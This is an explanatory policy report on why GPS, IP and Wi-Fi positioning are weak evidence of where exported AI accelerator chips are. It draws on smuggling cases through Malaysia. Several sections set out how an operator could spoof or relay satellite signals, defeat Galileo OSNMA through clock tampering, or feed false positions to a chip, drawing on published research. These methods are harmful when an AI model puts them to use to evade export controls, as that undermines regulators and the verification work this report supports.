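# Why GPS, IP geolocation and Wi-Fi positioning fail as trustworthy evidence of where an AI chip is

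## What a location check on an AI chip has to prove

Location verification for AI chips means establishing, usually from a distance, whether a particular chip is where its holder says it is. These chips, called accelerators, do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models, and Nvidia designs most of them. The United States restricts their export, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions and licenses exports to particular buyers and destinations. BIS has no dependable way to tell whether a chip stays at its destination after it arrives.

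Diversion usually begins with a lawful sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the common pattern, in which a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Contracts do little to prevent this. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had held every export permit and had signed agreements barring resale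 to restricted destinations.

Malaysia recurs in these cases. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a Californian with using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (The Straits Times, *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*). No court has yet tested the allegation. Two weeks after the arrest, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found over $12 million worth of AI chips inside 30 servers declared as ordinary electronic goods (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*).

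A new BIS rule followed in November. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). No license is needed if the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. BIS applies a presumption of denial in nearly all cases to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason for adding the five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

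In its announcement, BIS (2026) emphasized a different problem, remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing time in a data center abroad. A location check can't detect this, because a chip can be where its license requires while a prohibited customer uses it remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify.

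### The operator and the verifier

An operator, who holds the chips and runs the data center, reports that a rack of accelerators licensed for a site near Kuala Lumpur is there. A verifier, who might be a BIS officer, the chip maker or an independent auditor, has to decide whether to believe this location claim. A location claim is a claim that a given chip is in a place, or is not in a forbidden place, at a given time.

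The operator controls nearly everything between the chip and the verifier. It runs the building, so it decides who comes in and which radio signals reach the racks. It supplies the power, so it can stop the chip from responding by switching it off. Accelerators do not normally have antennas, so any antenna in the hall belongs to the operator. The operator also administers the host computer, the ordinary server that contains the accelerator and sends it work. Every message from the chip leaves through the operator's network.

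Most positioning technology was developed for users who have no reason to deceive it, such as a phone owner looking up her own position. Brass and Aarne (2024) note in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that even research on locating cloud data and tracking goods in transit mostly ignores owners who want to hide the asset.

Malaysian officials already face a situation close to the Kuala Lumpur case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, by November 2026 the trade ministry had spent months examining whether Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had re-exported AI servers that it imported for local data centers, and apparently still could not tell. The prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, which is a weaker claim than saying it is still there. Megaspeed hired a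 US law firm to take an inventory.

Honest operators also benefit from a sound location check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports would let owners show that their chips have not gone to restricted parties, which would make compliance cheaper. That benefit depends on the check reliably clearing honest operators. A method that often fails to confirm the location of a rack that has never moved will give the verifier a large number of false alarms.

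### Three claims, and the precision each one needs

The report from Kuala Lumpur could mean three things. A site claim is that the rack is in the named data center. A country claim is that it is somewhere in Malaysia, the country the license permits. An exclusion claim is only that it is not in a forbidden country such as China. If the site claim is true, so is the country claim, and if the country claim is true, so is the exclusion claim, but the reverse does not hold. If the rack has been moved to Jakarta, for example, only the exclusion claim is true.

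The precision needed follows from the map. Suppose that a check shows the chip to be within a distance D of some known point L. The exclusion claim holds if every forbidden place R lies farther from L than that:

min ‖L − R‖ > D

Brass and Aarne write this condition for checks that time a chip's replies, but it applies to any method that gives a center and a radius. The whole circle has to fall inside the border to support the country claim, and it can't be much bigger than the site to support the site claim.

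For a data center near Kuala Lumpur, a method with an error of several hundred kilometers can still prove the exclusion claim. The nearest countries in group D:5, according to the October 2023 list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), are Burma and Cambodia, each roughly 800 km away in a straight line. Hainan, the nearest large piece of China, is about 1,900 km away. For the country claim, the error cannot be much more than 100 km, because Singapore is about 300 km away and the Indonesian island of Sumatra is nearer still. For the site claim, the error can be a few hundred meters at most, and must be smaller where data centers stand side by side.

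Other places require more precision. Brass and Aarne give the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. An operator there needs roughly as much precision to support the weakest of the three claims as the Malaysian operator needs to show that its rack is in the right country.

The claim a location check has to prove depends first on the law. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes an earlier US scheme, since revoked, that required a country claim. It made one class of authorization conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had not left the intended destination country. The November 2026 rule also covers transfers within Malaysia, where a rack can end up in the wrong hands without crossing a border. An exclusion claim, such as proof that a chip is not in China, would reveal smuggling into China but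 not the resale in Southeast Asia that often precedes it.

Every location claim also applies to a particular time, so proof that the rack was near Kuala Lumpur in March does not show that it was there in April. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power or network connection, so no remote check can work and any diversion in transit goes undetected. A rack that stops responding may be on its way to Shenzhen, or it may be down for repairs. The verifier has failed to confirm that it is in Malaysia but has not shown that it is elsewhere. A sensible license would therefore set in advance how long the operator may leave a silence unexplained.

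### How hard the operator might try

The more determined an operator is to cheat, the stronger the evidence of a chip's location has to be. Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary from Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024). A minimally adversarial operator, such as a US technology company, spends little on cheating and is very averse to discovery. A covertly adversarial operator will spend substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden. Brass and Aarne put international shell companies in this class, along with firms that have suspicious ties to adversarial governments, and name the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei and the Russian internet company VK. An openly adversarial operator, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, spends very heavily and does not care who finds out.

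Against a minimally adversarial actor, an accurate but insecure method will probably do, because the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. Brass and Aarne call for exceptionally secure software or hardware against a covert adversary, and provably secure systems against an open one. Provable security matters most for hard export cases and for verifying treaties between states.

The verifier does not know which class the Kuala Lumpur operator belongs to, and the operator's class may change. A shell company that plans to vanish has strong reason to keep its deception secret until the chips cross the border, but little reason afterwards. It seems prudent to plan for the covert class, because moving a single rack can pay for a good deal of deception. The servers that customs officers found at Kuala Lumpur's airport were worth about $400,000 each.

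Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro, a US server maker, and two other men of sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Thousands of dummy servers allegedly filled the warehouse space. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Avellar and Grunewald add that the dummies allegedly carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm when inspectors came. If the charges are true, the scheme was designed to deceive inspectors on site, who had more evidence than a remote verifier does.

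### Where the position comes from

Brass and Aarne sort the available methods into three families. In one, which they call asset-reported, a device works out its own position from outside signals and sends the result to the verifier. GPS is the most familiar example, and it is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters.

Topology-based methods estimate a device's position by comparing what it is connected to or near with a record of known locations. They may use its IP address (the number internet traffic uses to reach a machine), the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, or the cell towers within range. Cell towers can locate a phone to within about 50 to 500 meters in most urban areas. An IP address usually gives only a city or country.

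Delay-based methods set an upper limit on a chip's distance from a landmark server, which is a server at a known place that the verifier trusts. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No message travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip cannot be far away. In Grunewald's example, published in Transformer, a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, and a short enough delay rules out that it is much farther away. Nvidia is developing software that works this way. The accuracy is poor, from about 10 km to 1,000 km depending on the method and where the servers are.

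Satellite positioning is by far the most accurate family and timing the least, and only the first two families in that ranking could support a site claim. The order changes when they are ranked by resistance to a dishonest operator. Brass and Aarne think that positions reported by the device or looked up from its surroundings are probably secure enough where the operator is very worried about getting caught, but they advise against relying on them alone for advanced AI chips. They consider timing the most promising family, though they concede that a sophisticated adversary can manipulate it too.

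They also separate finding a chip anywhere on Earth, with no prior idea of where it might be, from showing that it is outside a restricted country. The first task still has several unresolved problems. The second is easier, and they would probably add that ability to chips as soon as possible. Imprecise timing matters least for the second task. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists the verification of chip location as unsolved. Legislators may not wait for a solution. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips, had been cleared for the annual defense package by early December 2026 but was not yet law, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

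### What to ask of the evidence

Accuracy figures describe how a method performs when nobody interferes with it. When the operator may be lying, the verifier first needs to know who produced the signal. Whoever configures a Wi-Fi router chooses the network's name, and inside a data center that is the operator. Evidence also often passes through several parties. In satellite positioning, a satellite transmits a signal, a receiver computes a position from it, and a host computer forwards the result. A false answer can enter at any of these points, so the evidence is more trustworthy the fewer of them the operator controls.

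A genuine signal can still mislead, so the verifier also has to check whether someone could have replayed it, meaning passed it on late or in another place. A signal picked up in Kuala Lumpur and relayed to Shanghai keeps every mark of authenticity, and a receiver in Shanghai that accepts it will compute a position in Kuala Lumpur. Relaying takes time, which is one reason clocks matter so much in location checks.

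A location check must also tie the answer to the particular chip in the rack and to the present moment. A serial number on a sticker does neither. Modern accelerators can provide better evidence through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity with a secret key stored inside it. If the verifier sends a fresh random number and gets it back signed, whoever holds the key must have signed it after the verifier sent it.

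The verifier still has to trust that the key has stayed in the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites Nvidia's public documents, which place the key on the die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract it. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

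Suppose the operator near Kuala Lumpur sends in a reading from a satellite receiver on the data center's roof. The signal may have come from the satellites without being replayed, and the position may be accurate to within a few meters. But the reading gives only the receiver's position, and the rack could be in the hall below or in Shanghai.

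## Getting a satellite signal into a data hall

The operator near Kuala Lumpur would take its satellite reading on the roof because a receiver beside the rack would probably pick up no signal. Satellite signals are faint even outdoors, and concrete and metal surround the servers in a data hall. The American GPS and Europe's Galileo are two of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which all work in much the same way.

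### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts the time and the details of its own orbit. A receiver notes when the signal arrives, works out how long it was on the way and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. With a perfect clock, the distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position on the ground. Receivers have cheap clocks, however, and an error of one microsecond adds 300 meters to every distance. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to solve for it:

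P_i = ‖x − s_i‖ + c·b, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here P_i is the measured distance to satellite i, s_i is its position, c is the speed of light, b is the receiver's clock error and x is the receiver's position. Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for the three coordinates of x and for b. Engineers call the result a fix. Real receivers also correct for atmospheric delays and use more than four satellites when they can.

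A GPS receiver calculates its own position. The satellites only broadcast, so the US government, which runs GPS, has no record of who is listening or where, and a verifier can't ask it to confirm a reported position.

### How much signal is left indoors

The US government's *2020 SPS performance standard*, which covers the civilian GPS service, sets a minimum received power of −158.5 dBW (−128.5 dBm) for the main civil signal, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The unit dBm measures power relative to one milliwatt on a logarithmic scale, where every 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten. Satellites usually deliver a few decibels more than the minimum.

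The receiver has to pick this signal out of thermal noise, the random radio energy that everything at ordinary temperatures gives off. Thermal noise has a power of about −174 dBm in each hertz of bandwidth. The civil signal is spread over about 2 MHz, so the noise across that band totals −111 dBm, more than 50 times the signal's power. The receiver can still find the signal because it holds a copy of the code that each satellite repeats every millisecond. It slides its copy along the incoming signal until the two line up, when the signal adds up and most of the noise cancels out. The position of the match also gives the arrival time.

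Engineers describe reception by the ratio of the signal's power to the noise in one hertz, in units of dB-Hz. For the minimum signal outdoors:

−128.5 − (−174) = 45.5 dB-Hz

The receiver's own electronics add about 2 dB of noise, which leaves roughly 44 dB-Hz under an open sky. Each wall or roof in the way subtracts its own loss in decibels. *From Cell Towers to Satellites* (2025), a paper about phone service from space, gives losses for common materials at 1.8 to 2.5 GHz. The civil GPS signal has a slightly lower frequency, 1.575 GHz, so its losses are probably a little smaller.

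| Material in the way | Loss (dB) | Signal left, from 44 dB-Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Plain glass | 5–10 | 34–39 |
| Concrete wall | 20–30 | 14–24 |
| Glass with a heat-reflecting coating | 25–40 | 4–19 |

Metal blocks more of the signal than any of these. At this frequency a radio wave fades out within a few thousandths of a millimeter of aluminum or steel, so a continuous metal roof blocks it completely, and the hall gets only what leaks in through joints, ducts and doors. Steel bars inside concrete block part of the signal, and how much depends on their spacing. Losses add up across floors, and two concrete slabs take away 40 to 60 dB, which leaves 4 dB-Hz at best.

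An ordinary receiver starts to fail when obstacles weaken the signal by 10 to 20 dB, to a carrier-to-noise density somewhere between 25 and 35 dB-Hz. The trade magazine GPS World explains that the match between the code and the weakened signal then no longer stands out from the noise, so the receiver never detects the satellite.

High-sensitivity receivers detect weaker signals by adding up the signal for longer. Adding up 20 milliseconds instead of one improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 13 dB. Going beyond 20 milliseconds is harder because the satellite sends data at 50 bits per second, and a change of bit can reverse the signal and cancel what the receiver has collected. Receivers can get around this by squaring the partial sums, but squaring also amplifies the noise, so each further second improves sensitivity less. Designers of the first high-sensitivity receivers aimed for signals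 between −152 and −158 dBm, or roughly 14 to 20 dB-Hz. That is enough to receive a signal through one ordinary concrete wall, but not through two slabs or a metal roof.

These receivers usually can't read the satellite's data, including its orbit, from a signal that weak, so they have to get the data beforehand under an open sky or over a network. A phone gets it from its mobile carrier, but a receiver in a data hall would have to get it through the operator's network.

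### What measurements inside buildings show

Measured signal levels are consistent with this budget. *On the use of GNSS for Automatic Detection of Attenuating Environments* (2020) compared a receiver outdoors with the same receiver indoors, behind walls and windows that weaken radio signals. Indoors, most satellites came in at 15 to 20 dB-Hz and only three ever exceeded 25, while a good share exceeded 30 outdoors. The researchers warn against using these numbers as general thresholds, because they depend on the receiver and its antenna. *Automatic Detection of Indoor and Outdoor Scenarios using NMEA Message Data* (2018) found a similar result with smartphones, an average below 25 dB-Hz indoors and above 30 outdoors. Phones have small, poor antennas, which helps explain why even the outdoor readings are often well below 44 dB-Hz.

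It is less clear whether such signals are good enough for a position. *COIN-GPS*, a paper on a specialized indoor receiver, assumes that common receivers do not work indoors. It argues that they are highly unlikely to pick up four satellites there, and that reflections can put the estimated position miles away from the true one. But Kjærgaard, Blunck and colleagues, in *Indoor Positioning Using GPS Revisited*, tested the general belief that GPS is useless indoors and found it too pessimistic. With the best receivers of the time, GPS was available in many buildings with standard walls and roofs. The typical error was under 5 meters in wooden buildings and under 10 meters in most of the brick and concrete ones. The receiver in the 2020 study also used about as many satellites for its fix indoors as outdoors.

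GPS sometimes works indoors, and a receiver near the outer wall of a lightly built, single-story data center might well get a fix. But Kjærgaard and colleagues got their favorable results in ordinary buildings, and a data hall often has a metal roof, few or no windows, and rows of metal cabinets.

There appear to be no published measurements of satellite reception inside a data hall, so the claims in the policy literature rest on reasoning. Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper argues that chips in data centers are unlikely to receive satellite signals consistently because of the bare metal and radio interference around them. AI Frontiers makes the more cautious claim that the signals often can't get through the walls. Both claims are plausible given the signal budget, but a verifier who wants to know how often reception fails in practice would have to measure it. That would take only a few good receivers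 and visits to a dozen data centers.

### Adding a receiver to the accelerator

AI accelerators have no GNSS receiver, and Nvidia's delay-based location software does not add one. The software works without any change to the chip, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025).

A chip maker could build a receiver into the chip. According to IAPS, manufacturers would probably rather not give up the scarce space. They would also have to add the receiver during production, so it wouldn't help with accelerators already in the field. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys says that nearly all ways for a device to track its own location involve radio or network technology that the chip may not otherwise need. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon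 says his company looked at a related scheme for embedding location tracking in 2020 and found that it would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, partly because the final programming had to take place in secured rooms. An increase like that is too much for a cheap microcontroller, but it would hardly matter for servers that sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The antenna is a bigger problem than the price. The civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 cm, and a practical antenna for it is usually a few centimeters across. On the accelerator's package, it would take up space needed by the metal plate that carries away heat. On the circuit board, it would sit inside a metal server case in a metal cabinet. An antenna on top of the rack would avoid the case and the cabinet but would still be under the building's roof.

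One advantage of a built-in receiver is that the accelerator could sign the position with the secret key it uses for attestation, so the host computer could not alter it on the way to the verifier. The verifier could then tell that this particular chip had computed the position, but not where the signal came from, because in most halls the signal would have to come in through a cable.

### An antenna on the roof

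The obvious remedy is to put the antenna where it has a clear view of the sky. Many data centers already have such an antenna because their time servers, which synchronize the other machines' clocks, get the time from GPS.

The cable does little harm to the signal. A small amplifier in the antenna strengthens the signal and the noise equally before they enter the cable, so the ratio between them hardly changes on the way down. With typical values, GNSSource's *GNSS Engineering Tools*, an online calculator for antenna installations, gives a ratio of 48 dB-Hz at the end of 100 meters of cable. A receiver there works as well as one on the roof. A manual for a GPS clock from Symmetricom (2008), a maker of timing equipment, allows for a standard run of 150 feet (46 meters).

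The cable doesn't change the position either. Suppose that it delays the signal by a time t. Every satellite's signal comes down the same cable, so every measured distance grows by the same amount:

P_i = ‖x_antenna − s_i‖ + c·(b + t)

The receiver can't separate the cable's delay t from its own clock error b, so it solves for their sum and computes the antenna's position, regardless of where the receiver is. A 100-meter cable delays the signal by 0.4 to 0.5 microseconds and makes the receiver's clock wrong by the same amount, so installers of GPS clocks normally enter the cable's delay by hand.

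If an operator used a splitter to connect 500 accelerators to one roof antenna, all 500 would report the antenna's position. A repeater, which picks up the signals outside and retransmits them inside, has the same effect on every ordinary receiver within range. *Indoor positioning based on GPS-repeaters (2009)* describes a theoretical design in which several repeaters transmit in turn and a modified receiver finds its own position inside the building. In simulations, it was accurate to less than a meter. But the receiver would depend on repeaters at known positions, and in a data center the operator would install them.

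If the operator is honest, the antenna is perhaps 100 meters from the rack, and an error of that size is small enough even for a site claim, unless the next data center is very close. A dishonest operator can exploit the fix's dependence on the antenna's location, because the signal doesn't show whether the cable ends at the licensed rack. Strong reception doesn't show this either. Readings well above 40 dB-Hz almost certainly mean that the antenna had a clear view of the sky, since a signal that had come through a roof would be much weaker. They confirm only that the receiver was getting its signal from an outdoor antenna or something that imitates one.

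*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment, suggesting that satellite services could complement or even replace internet-based checks, particularly for chips near the border of a restricted country, where accuracy matters most. It points to services with better protection against false signals, and adds that a secure clock near the chip may be necessary to detect genuine signals that arrive late. But it predicts that the chips' owners or users would have to set up the antennas, which would put the party being checked in charge of the installation.

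The verifier could send its own technician to install the antenna, run the cable to the rack and seal both ends. The technician would then have seen the rack, which is better evidence of its location than any satellite reading. After the visit, the readings would be only as trustworthy as the seals, so the verifier would have to check the seals regularly. This might suit a few very large sites that inspectors visit anyway, but it would be hard to justify for thousands of small ones.

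### What a missing fix is worth

Suppose that the Kuala Lumpur operator has no rooftop antenna. It puts a receiver next to the rack and reports that the receiver can't find its position. The verifier might be tempted to hold this against the operator. Whether it should depends on how much more likely a missing fix is if the rack has been moved:

odds of diversion after the report = odds before × P(no fix | moved) / P(no fix | not moved)

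A diverted rack would most likely end up in another data hall, where reception is just as bad. A missing fix is then about equally likely whether or not a rack has been diverted, so reporting one barely changes the odds of diversion. If 10 of 1,000 licensed racks have been smuggled to China, and receivers fail in 90 percent of data halls everywhere, the verifier receives 900 reports of a missing fix, 9 of them from smuggled racks. That is 1 percent, the same share as among all 1,000 racks.

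Poor satellite reception in data halls is a problem for any rule that depends on a fix. Brass and Aarne discuss region locking, in which a chip stops working if it can't verify its location. If the chip had to find its position by satellite, it would shut down in many of the halls where it is allowed to be. The manufacturer could avoid this by letting the chip run without a fix, but then a smuggler could get around the lock by keeping the antenna disconnected.

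Regulators could instead require every operator to install a rooftop antenna and report a position from it. They could then penalize an operator that failed to report for breaching its license, without proving that anything had moved. A missing report would still be poor evidence of diversion, because moving a rack would not stop a separate receiver on the roof from working. If the receiver stops after a year of regular reports, the verifier has good reason to ask why, but the most likely cause is a damaged cable or a lightning strike.

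## Deciding whether a satellite position is genuine

Suppose the operator near Kuala Lumpur puts an antenna on the roof and reports a position every day. The receiver computes that position from whatever signals reach it, so the verifier has to decide whether they came straight from the satellites overhead. The operator could be spoofing the receiver, which means sending it false signals so that it computes a false position or time. The operator could also be replaying genuine signals that an antenna picked up somewhere else. Cryptography now defends well against forged signals but much less well against replay.

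### Why civil GPS is easy to imitate

Military GPS receivers use secret codes, while everyone else uses a civil signal whose codes, frequency and data format are public because manufacturers need them to build receivers. The civil signal carries no digital signature. *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that anyone with the right hardware can therefore transmit GPS signals, and that standard receivers don't check whether the data in them is plausible. The real signal is also so faint at ground level that a small nearby transmitter can easily be stronger, and a receiver that picks up two similar signals tracks the stronger one.

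A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of the signals, so anyone who controls the arrival times controls the position. To place a receiver at x′, an imitator sends signals that arrive as they would at x′:

P_i = ‖x′ − s_i‖ + c·b′

The receiver's real location doesn't appear in these equations, so when the receiver solves them in the usual way, it gets the false position x′ and a clock error b′, both of which the imitator can choose. One transmitting antenna is enough, because the position depends only on the differences between arrival times, and signals from a single antenna keep those differences wherever the receiver is. Tippenhauer and colleagues prove that every receiver within range then computes the same false position, with slightly different clock errors.

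### What researchers have done to other people's receivers

A receiver that is already tracking the real satellites is harder to deceive without anyone noticing. Tippenhauer and colleagues connected a commercial receiver by cable to a simulator that produced both the legitimate signals and the attacker's, and tried to change the position the receiver reported without interrupting its fix. The false signals had to arrive within about 75 nanoseconds of the real ones, so an attacker would need to know the distance to the receiver to within about 22 meters. With larger errors, the receiver lost track of the satellites. The researchers tested only one model and did not claim that the figure applies to others.

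A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys carried out this kind of takeover at sea in June 2013, aboard a 213-foot yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. From the upper deck, two students broadcast faint false signals toward the ship's two GPS antennas and slowly overpowered the real ones. No alarm went off, and UT Austin says the ship's equipment could not distinguish the false signals from authentic ones. The yacht ended up on a parallel course hundreds of meters from its intended track, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*. Humphreys said everyone could feel the ship turn while the chart display showed a straight line. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys conclude that modern ships depend crucially on satellite navigation despite their other sensors, and that an attacker can disguise the deception as the effect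 of slow ocean currents.

By 2018, a portable GPS spoofer could be built for about $223. *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, describes one that could take over the GPS of a phone in another car from 40 to 50 meters away. A driver might notice a crude false position, because it soon produces an instruction to turn where there is no road. The researchers' software therefore looked for false positions whose directions would fit the streets the driver could see. On 600 recorded taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, it found an average of 1,547 possible false routes per trip. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 people followed the directions to the wrong destination.

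Spoofing also happens outside experiments. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) cites reports of suspected spoofing that affected thousands of ships and other GPS devices in Shanghai. By 2025, airline crews routinely faced false positions over the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime analytics firm Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positioning in and around the Persian Gulf. Such counts overstate the amount of spoofing because they usually include jamming, which drowns out the real signal without replacing it with a false one.

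### When the operator holds the receiver

All of these attackers had to deceive a receiver that belonged to someone else, so they had to get close to it, overpower the real signal and avoid alarming the person relying on it. A data center operator owns the receiver, or at least the building around it, and can disconnect the antenna. The operator then doesn't need to overpower the real signal or align false signals with it. There is no crew or driver to become suspicious, and the metal and concrete that keep satellite signals out of a data hall also make it less likely that anyone outside will detect false ones.

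Tippenhauer and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that an attacker who fully controls the signals reaching each receiver's antenna can trivially make it report any location. They exclude that case from their analysis and study attackers who must broadcast over the air, but a verifier of AI chips would normally have to deal with an attacker who has full control.

Signing a position report does not prove that the position is genuine. Tippenhauer and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a cargo truck whose GPS unit sits in a tamper-proof case and sends cryptographically authenticated reports to a monitoring center. A thief who drives alongside with a spoofer can steal the truck while the unit keeps sending correctly authenticated reports of a false position. An accelerator with a built-in receiver would have the same weakness, and the potential attacker would already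 have possession of it. IAPS makes the same point about region locking. An operator could feed a locked chip false signals that place it in a permitted country, and the regulator would have no way to tell.

Other regulators already depend on satellite receivers held by people with a reason to cheat. Fishing boats report their positions to the authorities that police closed waters, and European trucks carry devices that record drivers' hours and locations. Both groups of regulators use tamper-resistant equipment. A newer defense, which authenticates the satellite signal itself, is meant to help them, among others.

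### How Galileo authenticates its data

Galileo's defense is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver check that the data in a civil signal came from Galileo. The data includes each satellite's orbit and clock corrections, which the receiver needs to turn arrival times into a position. OSNMA has only 20 bits per second per satellite, so it uses short tags instead of signing every message with a private key. Signatures, which receivers could check with a public key, would be simpler but are too long. A tag is a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key, so someone without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered data.

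A receiver checks a tag with the same key Galileo used to make it, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them. Galileo therefore releases each key only after it has finished using it. In one 30-second block, the satellite broadcasts its navigation data. In the next it sends a tag for that data, computed with a key that nobody outside Galileo has yet. In the third it releases the key. The receiver then recomputes the tag from its stored data, and if the two tags match, the data came from someone who had the key before its release.

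The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo generates its keys as a chain, in which each key is the hash of the next one (a hash is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse):

K_i = Hash(K_{i+1})

It releases the keys in the reverse of the order in which it made them, starting with K_0, which it signs with an ordinary digital signature. A receiver checks each new key by hashing it repeatedly. If this produces K_0, the key belongs to the chain. Nobody can work out the next key from the ones already released, because that would mean reversing the hash.

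This depends on the receiver knowing the time. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data, so the receiver must be sure that the data and tag arrived before the key was released. For normal tags, OSNMA requires the receiver's clock to agree with Galileo's time to within 30 seconds. A slower type of tag allows another five minutes. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) warns that a receiver that breaks this rule is open to arbitrary forgery. It recommends getting the time from an external clock or a secure network connection if the receiver has no earlier time to rely on.

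Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, describe OSNMA as the only operational service that authenticates satellite navigation messages. Receivers from major manufacturers such as Septentrio and u-blox support it. But OSNMA's time check only compares the receiver's clock with the time in the signal, so a signal with the wrong time passes if the receiver's clock agrees with it. Wang and colleagues tampered with the clocks of two commercial and two software receivers and sent them false signals to match, and all four accepted the false positions as authentic.

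The attack depends entirely on access to the receiver's clock and does not break OSNMA's cryptography. Wang and colleagues note that receivers may get the time from a host computer or from network time services that lack strong authentication. An operator of AI chips runs the host and the network, so it would have that access unless the clock were inside the chip and protected.

The verifier can detect this attack by checking the satellite time. A forger can use only keys that Galileo has already released, so a forged signal always carries a time in the past. When the chip signs the verifier's fresh random number, it can include its position and the satellite time in the reply. The verifier can then compare that time with its own clock, which the operator can't alter, unlike the receiver's. A signal forged with last month's keys would carry last month's time, as would a signal recorded last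 month.

### Chimera, military codes and STL

The United States is developing an authentication scheme for civil GPS called Chimera (Chips Message Robust Authentication). It authenticates the data, as OSNMA does, and also part of the ranging code, the rapid sequence that a receiver uses to time the signal's arrival. The satellite replaces some pieces of the public code with secret markers. A receiver records the signal and gets the key to the markers later, after about 6 seconds over a fast network channel or about 3 minutes through the satellite signal itself. It then checks the recording for the markers, which an imitator can't produce in advance.

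Chimera isn't available yet. Motallebighomi and colleagues reported in 2022 that the US Air Force planned to test it on an experimental satellite in 2023, but the satellite, NTS-3, did not launch until August 2025.

Military GPS keeps its whole ranging code secret, so nobody without the key can generate the signal, but an attacker can still relay it. According to *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (2023), relaying is the only thing an attacker can do with any signal that has an authenticated code. Military GPS receivers are also restricted to authorized military users, and the US government is unlikely to give its military keys to data centers in Southeast Asia that it suspects of smuggling. IAPS considers encrypted GPS frequencies a promising defense against spoofing, but probably not feasible for AI chips at the moment and possibly vulnerable to replay.

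Satellite Time and Location (STL), a commercial service from the satellite company Iridium, avoids the military restriction. It broadcasts encrypted signals from communications satellites in low orbit. Iridium advertises a signal about a thousand times (30 dB) stronger than GPS. That would make up for the loss through one ordinary concrete wall, though probably not through a continuous metal roof. In some buildings, an STL receiver beside the rack could therefore work without a rooftop antenna. The encryption makes the signal hard to forge as long as the keys in the receiver stay secret. STL might be the best satellite service available for this purpose. But like the others, it sends signals only one way, from satellite to receiver, and an operator could pick up the signal in one place and relay it to another.

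### Why a replayed signal passes

A relay that carries genuine Galileo signals from an antenna near Kuala Lumpur to a rack in Shanghai works like the cable from the rooftop antenna, but is 3,750 km long. The receiver again reports the antenna's position and mistakes the delay for an error in its own clock. Every tag matches because the data is genuine and arrives only a small fraction of a second late.

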